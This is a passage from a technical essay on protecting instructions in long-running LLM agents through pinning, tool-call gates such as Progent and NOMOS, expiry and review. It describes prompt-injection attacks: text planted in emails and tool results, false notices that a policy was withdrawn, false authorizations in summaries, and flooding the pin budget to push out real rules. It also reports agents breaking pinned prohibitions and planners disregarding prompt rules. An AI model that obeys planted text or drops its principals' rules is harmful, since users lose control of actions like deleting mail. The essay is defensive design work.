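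Chen concludes that operators need a channel outside the text to exercise their authority. For example, an operator could change pins through an authenticated settings page, and the harness could ignore any request in the conversation to change them. Santos-Grueiro applies the same principle when a policy first enters the system. A classifier may help rank policies by relevance, but a text can get authority only from the harness's record of where it came from.

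With such a channel, no message in the context could remove a pin. But the model might still believe a false message and disobey the pinned rule. Stopping the action requires a check outside the model.

### Checking the tool call in code

Models can also stop following a rule that is still in their context, even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage put 12 models through a scripted debugging session. On the second turn, each model read a file containing eight formatting rules. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number, and five were prohibitions, such as not using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report, and a program checked it against the rules. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 but only 33%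 at turn 16. It included the incident number in every report at both turns.

These figures come from one model and one rule, with 30 trials at each point, and they are among the worst in the study. The same model kept to the ban on writing in the first person in at least 97% of its reports, and Gemma 4 31B hardly ever broke any rule. Mistral's own earlier bullet points were also in its context and may have encouraged more of them. Gamage didn't test security rules, such as never revealing a password. Still, the contexts reached only about 35,000 tokens, well within what these models can read, so keeping a rule in context doesn't guarantee that a model will keep following it. Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions every few turns but didn't test this.

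A program between the model and its tools can check each proposed call against a set of rules and block any call that breaks them, even if the model isn't attending to the rules. For Yue's inbox, it would block every call to the deletion tool until she approved. Compaction can't remove this rule from the program. If the model forgets the rule and tries to delete a message, the program can return an explanation with the refusal, which reminds the model of the rule.

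*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind. Each rule names a tool and limits the values the agent can pass to it, for example by allowing Slack messages only if the recipient is Alice. The system blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and can propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, software that can prove whether one set of permissions contains another, checks each change. Changes that only narrow the agent's permissions take effect at once, but any that widen them need approval.

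Progent was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant text in emails, files and other data to redirect an agent. Without a defense, 39.9% of attacks succeeded. Progent reduced this to 1.0%, even though every widening of its rules was approved automatically. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every proposed widening, no attacks succeeded, and only 6% of the changes needed review.

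Progent's rules come mainly from what the user has asked for, so they don't show how accurately a model can translate a written policy. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) addresses this directly with a compiler that turns a policy's text into rules for a gate on tool calls. The compiler uses a language model to extract candidate rules, sampling it several times and discarding candidates that too few of the samples agree on. Ordinary code then checks whether each rule can work with the agent's tools, and repairs or rejects those that can't. The finished gate decides on each call within microseconds, without consulting a model.

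The model's translations needed a lot of correction. The code flagged 37% of the 79 candidate rules for an airline, and 13% of the 53 for a retailer, as unworkable as written. One candidate turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a ban on all tools, including the two lookup tools needed to log the customer in, until the customer had logged in. A stronger model made some of the same kinds of mistakes. Six of its 91 candidates depended on information that the relevant tool doesn't accept. The final sets contained ten rules for the airline and five for the retailer.

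Yu and colleagues tested these rules on a benchmark of simulated customer service, using an agent that ran on an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters. Without the gate, 66% of the airline agent's changes to customers' records broke the policy (234 of 353 calls). With it, 2.6% did (3 of 116). For the retailer, the rate fell from 31% to 7%. Under a more lenient reading of when a customer has confirmed a change, the airline agent's rate without the gate was 37%, and the gate still reduced violations about 14-fold. The agents completed at least as many tasks with the gate as without it.

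These rates cover only the clauses encoded in a reference version of the policy, so they don't count violations of other clauses. But the gate has a clear advantage over pinning because it records facts such as a customer's confirmation only from the user's messages and real tool results, and ignores the model's claims. It would therefore not accept a false authorization in a summary, of the kind Chu found.

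### Legitimate work that the checks block

Yu and colleagues also ran Progent and their own system on the same 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, with the same model:

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0% | 70.8% |

One system's developers ran this comparison, and its 16 tasks are too few to establish which system blocks less of the user's legitimate work. One task shows how each kind of rule can fail. The user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, without naming the recipient. Progent's model couldn't identify the payee from this request, so its rules let some payments to the attacker through. The NOMOS rule allowed payments only to people the user had named or dealt with before. It blocked payments to the attacker, but also payment of the real bill, because the payee's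 account number appeared only in the file.

Some rules are difficult to express in code. Of the five organizational policies in Chen's experiments, the spending limit, the ban on outside recipients and the required server region need only simple comparisons. The rule to write emails in English needs software that can identify a language. The rule about where to send status reports would probably need a model to judge whether an email is a status report. Gamage's ban on bullet points doesn't involve a tool call, so a gate on tools would never detect a violation. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) adds that a compact rule language may not capture conditions about time or probability.

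A rule that blocks the mail program's deletion tool also has little effect if the agent can delete the same messages with a general-purpose tool, such as a shell. Shi and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in the version of Progent that works without changes to the agent's code, which can't check tools built into the agent.

### Translation brings judgment back

To turn a policy into code, someone has to decide which sentences are rules and what they require. A model doing this can make errors much like a compactor's. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a model may omit a clause, add one that the policy doesn't contain or misstate a condition, and that enforcement can't recover a condition missing from the rules. According to *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026), repeated runs on the same policy can produce different rules. Yu and colleagues traced one unauthorized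 calendar entry to a compiled rule that was weaker than the clause it came from, so compiling a policy into code can weaken it, as summarizing can. *ToolGuardian* (2026) cautions that "determinism is not the same as correctness", because code applies a wrong rule as consistently as a right one.

But the model translates a policy under much better conditions than it summarizes a session. It works before the agent starts, from a document that is mostly rules, and it doesn't have to make room for anything else. A person can read ten finished rules in a few minutes. The operator can also test them on records of past sessions. When Yu and colleagues did this during development, they found that one rule would have blocked 95.9% of the calls it applied to in sessions where the agent had completed its task correctly. An error that gets through will affect every session until somebody notices it,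 but a single correction then fixes it for all later sessions.

A rule that a user types halfway through a session gets none of this preparation. The harness can pin it immediately because it came from the user, but the model still has to obey it. To enforce the rule in code, a model has to translate it on the spot, as Progent's model does with the user's request. Progent reduces the risk from a mistranslation by blocking whatever its rules don't allow. If its model overlooked "don't action until I tell you to", the agent still couldn't delete the mail unless the model had also given it permission to. The model might make that mistake if the request was about which messages to delete. If the model is too cautious, it blocks work that the user wanted done.

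## Letting the model add protection but not remove it

A harness that pins text by source doesn't protect the email ban in a document the assistant loaded for itself, and few users will write code for a rule they think of halfway through a session. Someone has to read such text and judge whether to protect it, and often only the model is available to do so. A designer can limit the harm from the model's errors by allowing it to make some changes to pins but not others. The table shows one way to divide these permissions. It is a reconstruction, since published systems implement only parts of it.

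| | Add a pin | Edit a pin | Remove a pin | Restore pruned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes, by quoting | No | No, but it can propose a removal | Yes |
| User | Yes | Any except the operator's | Any except the operator's | Yes |
| Operator | Yes | Any | Any | Yes |

The model can't edit pins because an edit can remove protection. If it changed "ask before deleting mail" to "ask before deleting important mail", most of Yue's inbox would lose its protection. It can pin only exact quotations, with their source attached, because otherwise it could pin a false statement that Yue had approved everything. The operator's pins take priority over the user's, as in Shi and colleagues' Progent, which lets an organization set fixed rules that users can tighten but not loosen.

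### What the add-only rule guarantees

Under these rights the set of pins never shrinks unless a principal acts. If *P*ₜ is the set of pins after step *t*, then

*P*ₜ ⊆ *P*ₜ₊₁

at every step where no principal has intervened. A principal can intervene in advance, for example by setting an expiry date.

The closest published equivalent is Progent's rule that an agent's permissions can't grow without approval, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes a similar scheme in which a user's stated intent can reduce an agent's authority during a session but never expand it.

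Progent's guarantee is stronger, because a solver can prove that one set of permissions contains another. No solver can do this for English sentences, and an added sentence can loosen a rule. If the model pins Yue's remark "fine, go ahead" without the question she was answering, the remark could look like permission to delete everything. The add-only rule guarantees that her original words stay in the context, but the model still has to interpret all the pins together.

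The add-only rule prevents wrongful unpinning. In the earlier illustration, a valid pin had a 67% chance of lasting through 20 reviews, whereas under this rule it always lasts. Planted text can't get the pin removed either. Chen put a false notice that a policy had been withdrawn into a tool result, which the harness then summarized. Agents broke the pinned rule in only 2% of episodes.

The rule doesn't protect an instruction that the model never pinned, so whether that instruction survives still depends on the compactor. But the rule does make it safer for the model to review its instructions again, because it can pin ones it missed without the risk of unpinning ones it was right to pin. For example, if the model missed "Maria is on leave until Monday" at first, it could pin the line when Maria's name comes up an hour later, provided the line is still in the context.

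### Missing fewer instructions

The simplest way to miss fewer instructions is to pin when in doubt. If losing an instruction does harm *L* on average, and keeping a pin does harm *c*, a sentence is worth pinning when the chance that it is a standing instruction exceeds *c*/*L*. If a loss is 50 times as harmful as a pin, the harness should pin anything with a chance above 2%. TypeCompact pins when its classifier abstains, whereas the extractor by Wang and colleagues discards doubtful cases. Discarding them keeps the list short, but is probably the wrong choice for an agent that can delete mail. Neither policy helps when a classifier is confidently wrong, as it might be about the penicillin allergy.

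Users can catch some of these mistakes if the harness shows them what it has pinned. The best time to do this is just after they send a message, when Yue, for instance, would know which sentence to look for. Suppose the pin step finds 88% of instructions and users notice half of the misses. Recall rises to 94%, and the chance that 20 instructions all end up pinned rises from 8% to 29%. Nobody seems to have measured how many misses users notice, but they would surely notice fewer if they had to find the gap in a list of 200 pins.

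A second model can also search for instructions, and the harness can pin whatever either model selects. This helps only where the second model's errors differ from the first's. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested the idea on a related task, finding errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Each piece contained five errors. Two reviews by Opus in fresh sessions together found 42.7% of them, while one review by Opus and one by a model from another developer found 56.7%.

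The mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the second model may simply have been the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better alone than Opus. Song also couldn't verify the records of the Opus reviews, which contain no raw model output.

A model from another company may still make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. The three were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together they provide as much evidence as about 1.4 independent judges, by the formula *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. The errors of a frontier judge and a small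 open-weight judge had an average correlation of only 0.07.

If two judges each miss a share *m* of the instructions, and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss a given instruction with probability *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*). For judges that each miss 12%, that is 7.4% at a correlation of 0.56 and 2.2% at 0.07. A weaker second judge that misses 30% would still bring the joint figure down to 4.6% at the lower correlation, so it would be more useful than a strong judge whose misses have a 0.56 correlation with the first's. It would also add more unnecessary pins. These correlations come from comparing answers, and nobody has shown that they hold for spotting instructions.

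The evidence on model families is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges accept wrong answers when they share the error, especially when the answers come from models of their own family. But Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between frontier judges from different providers (0.42) as among Gemini models (0.40). *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar errors as they become more capable, so the most capable model may not be the most useful second judge.

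### Ending a pin without leaving it to the model

Yue's instruction included an expiry condition, "until I tell you to". A harness could store that condition with the pin and release the pin when the condition is met. This is compatible with the add-only rule because the user chose the condition.

Code can check a date or whether someone has pressed an approval button, but other conditions require interpretation. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark on agents' outdated memories, uses a prompt that calls for calculating an exact end date when a state lasts "for 6 weeks" and for using common sense when a state is temporary, such as an urgent deadline. A harness should release a pin by itself only when code can check the condition. If any friendly remark in the chat could count as Yue's confirmation, a model would again be deciding when her rule ends.

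Computer security relies heavily on expiry. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes credentials that lapse unless renewed and leases that grant access for a fixed term. A permission that expires too early is inconvenient but safe, whereas a prohibition that expires too early gives the agent a power it shouldn't have. Approvals should therefore have a default lifetime, but pinned prohibitions should not. For example, permission to delete ten newsletters could end after ten deletions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends tracking the number of uses and the state of the task as well as the time, because a credential can outlast its task or expire in the middle of it.

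Other pins end because the user changes their mind. In these cases, the model can propose a removal for the user to approve. The harness should show the original pinned sentence next to the remark that seems to revoke it, because a paraphrase by the model could repeat its misreading. In the earlier illustration, if the user rejects nine out of ten mistaken proposals, the pin's chance of lasting through 20 reviews rises from 67% to 96%. If the user rejects only half, the chance rises to 82%.

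Too many approval requests can make users careless. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns of this approval fatigue and of broad "remember my approval" grants. In Progent, few changes needed approval, and fewer attacks succeeded when the harness automatically denied all those requests than when it approved them. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that real users will sometimes approve the wrong change.

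*Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a system that asks the user for approval less often by recording what each permission depends on. When the user changes an instruction, the system cancels only the affected permissions and asks only for the approval that is missing. It relies on authenticated confirmation, so the answer has to come through a channel that someone can't fake by sending an email.

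### Self-GC: the model proposes and the harness checks

*Self-GC* (Hao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division of labour to all pruning. The system runs at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. The harness gives every user turn and tool result an identifier. When the context gets long, a separate model call, the planner, reads a copy of it and names items to fold, mask or prune, but never rewrites the context itself. Folding moves the exact text to storage and leaves a pointer, masking cuts out a repetitive middle part, and pruning removes the item with no guarantee of recovery.

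The harness first tries the plan on a copy. It discards invalid targets and any edit to the latest turn, resolves overlaps and estimates the savings. It applies an accepted plan only between turns, and only if the expected savings outweigh the cost of the planner call and of reprocessing text that the model provider had cached.

Hao and colleagues replayed recorded sessions and compared Self-GC with four fixed rules, such as folding the oldest turns first. GPT-5.5 then judged whether the remaining context still supported what had actually happened next in each session. The table gives the fixed rule that did best on each set:

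| Sessions | Method | Text removed | Later turns unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 difficult sessions | Best fixed rule | 68% | 70% |
| 33 difficult sessions | Self-GC | 44% | 85% |
| 332 ordinary sessions | Best fixed rule | 40% | 87% |
| 332 ordinary sessions | Self-GC, three planner models | 31–34% | 91–95% |

Self-GC also removed less text, and that alone may explain part of its advantage. On the difficult set, the difference of 28 sessions against 23 could be due to chance. In live use, accounts with Self-GC sent the main agent 10% to 15% fewer tokens during the day, not counting the tokens the planner used.

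Despite a prompt instruction to leave the latest turn unchanged, three planner models proposed compressing it in 25 of 330, 15 of 330 and 12 of 328 plans. The harness discarded all of these edits. This is the most useful result for pinning because it shows that even a simple, explicit rule about what to protect failed 4% to 8% of the time when only a prompt enforced it.

Older instructions have no such protection. The planner is prompted to keep policies and user corrections, and in one session it kept a user's warning not to replace a table header, which the oldest-first rule had hidden behind a summary. But the harness accepts older user turns as valid targets, so it would carry out a plan to fold Yue's message. If planners did this as often as they touched the latest turn, an instruction would have a 45% to 69% chance of surviving ten plans. Hao and colleagues didn't report how often planners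 fold instructions, so the true rate could be much lower. This looks easy to fix, since a harness that already discards edits to one turn could do the same for every pinned turn.

### Agent-Controlled Forgetting: every removal is reversible

Franke's code protects instructions by letting the model set aside only tool results. The model submits a batch of result identifiers, with a short note for each, and the harness rejects the whole batch if any identifier is invalid. Otherwise it archives the original results, then replaces them with the notes. If the model later asks for an original, the harness adds it at the end of the context without running the tool again. A separate compaction process could still summarize all the other messages, including the instructions.

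In the debugging case that ended with about a quarter of the usual context, the model, GLM-5.3-flash, archived 26 results. It replaced 2.25 million characters with 9,709 characters of notes, and every archived original matched the recorded tool output exactly. The estimated cost fell from about $4.38 to between $1.28 and $1.44, although the agent made more requests and took 17% longer.

Neither agent's work was consistently better. In an unrelated follow-up task, only the agent with the archive wrote a server that shut down properly, but its server hung when its network port was already in use, which the other agent's server handled correctly. In an earlier design task, the agent with the archive scored 4 out of 12, and the agent that kept everything scored 6. Archiving saved nothing in an application-building task. These are single runs, so they show little more than that the savings depend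 on how much bulky output the work produces.

Franke's design pins text by source and lets the model judge only the rest. Like other designs that pin by source, it doesn't protect a policy document that the agent loads with a tool, because the document counts as a tool result. The model may archive the document and write a note that leaves out the email ban.

### Why restoring text doesn't bring back a forgotten rule

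In that case the ban is still in the archive, and the model is allowed to restore it. It probably won't, because nothing in an ordinary request to send an email prompts it to look for a ban that is no longer in its context. Hao and colleagues call this type of failure recovery-routing loss, in which the text is in storage but the context gives too little indication of when to fetch it. Franke's main test provides no evidence either way, because the agent never restored anything.

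A better label helps somewhat. In *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026), the harness replaces a removed file with a line that gives its path and length, along with an instruction to reread the file if the model needs the content. This is usually enough for source code. But if the removed file is a 187-line policy, the model can't tell from its path and length that the policy covers the email it is about to send. A note that mentioned the ban on outside email would keep that rule in context, which is most of what a pin does.

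Xu and colleagues argue that, besides a lossless archive, an agent needs information about what it holds and what it has archived. But their proof that recovery is necessary relies on something revealing, after compression, which block the agent needs, and a forgotten prohibition has no such cue. The harness could perhaps supply one by searching the archived instructions for mentions of deletion whenever the agent calls a deletion tool. The model then wouldn't need to remember that a rule exists, but the search would have to find rules that don't use the expected words.

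### Two hundred pins

If nothing leaves the pinned set, it grows throughout the session. Suppose the model adds one pin of 47 tokens, the average length in Chen's tests, every 10 turns. After 2,000 turns, the 200 pins take up 9,400 tokens, which is 9.4% of a 100,000-token context but 29% of a 32,000-token one. Since the model rereads its pins at every turn, it processes about 9.4 million pinned tokens over the session, which would cost less than $2 at the prices Franke recorded.

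The cost and the space used are therefore tolerable at this rate. But a model that pins when in doubt might add a pin every three turns and end up with about 31,000 tokens of them. Of the 200 pins, 46 would be mistakes if the share of real constraints were 77%, as an annotator found in the test by Zerhoudi and colleagues. Chen's test with 15 irrelevant pins is too small to show how models would perform with hundreds.

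*ClawVM* (Rafique and Bindschaedler, 2026) describes a memory system for agents like OpenClaw that reserves space for pinned constraints before dividing up the rest. In one test, three pinned items needed 60 tokens but only 40 were available. Pinned text was missing ten times, as it was under the two other methods tested, but ClawVM recorded each case as a fault that a developer could diagnose. It can also save room by reducing a constraint to a few structured fields, which it prepares when the text first arrives. This carries the same risk of weakening a rule as summarizing it does.

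Once there is no more room to save, a designer has four options:

| Response | Who chooses what to leave out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to continue | Nobody | The work stops |
| Ask the user | The user | Delay, and careless answers |
| Split the task | Code or a person, by fixed criteria | Extra work to divide and recombine it |
| Let the model rank the pins | The model | It may drop a rule that still matters |

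Refusing protects every pin and suits an agent that could do serious damage before anyone noticed. Asking the user is better if they are available, especially if the harness offers them the oldest pins and those with no recent connection to the work. Splitting the task works when different rules govern different tools. A part of the job that can only read mail doesn't need the rules about deleting it, and code can work this out from the list of tools, as in Santos-Grueiro's selection of active policies. If a model decided which rules each part needed, splitting would amount to ranking.

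Only ranking necessarily brings the regress back, because the model must again predict which instructions will matter. This prediction is easier than the compactor's, since the model compares 200 short sentences instead of finding one among thousands. But ranking also allows pinned instructions to be removed without a principal's action. An attacker could exploit this by planting dozens of rule-like sentences in emails and getting the model to pin them, which would fill the budget and force out a real rule. If the harness stopped when the budget was full, the same attack would halt the agent but wouldn't remove the rule.

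### Wrong pins that stay

Under the add-only rule, mistaken additions stay pinned until someone intervenes. Most are harmless, such as a note that the backend uses HTTPS. An outdated instruction is worse because it conflicts with what the user now wants, but the model can add the update without removing the old instruction. When Yue allows the agent to delete promotional mail, the model can pin her new message beside the old rule, with both dates, so that both are available in later steps. If the model has misunderstood her, the old rule is still there, so the mistake can be corrected.

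The harness can also spread the cleanup across tasks. If the 2,000 turns consist of 20 tasks, each task produces about ten pins. When a task ends, the harness could let the user choose which of that task's pins to keep, and keep them all if the user doesn't respond. The user can read ten sentences in less than a minute and still remembers what they were for.

The harness should treat pins differently if the model took them from emails, web pages or other documents, because no principal wrote them. It could let these pins lapse at the end of the task unless the user or operator confirms them. A real policy in a loaded document would then need one confirmation to stay pinned. A malicious sentence in an email would disappear when the task ended, though it could influence the agent until then.
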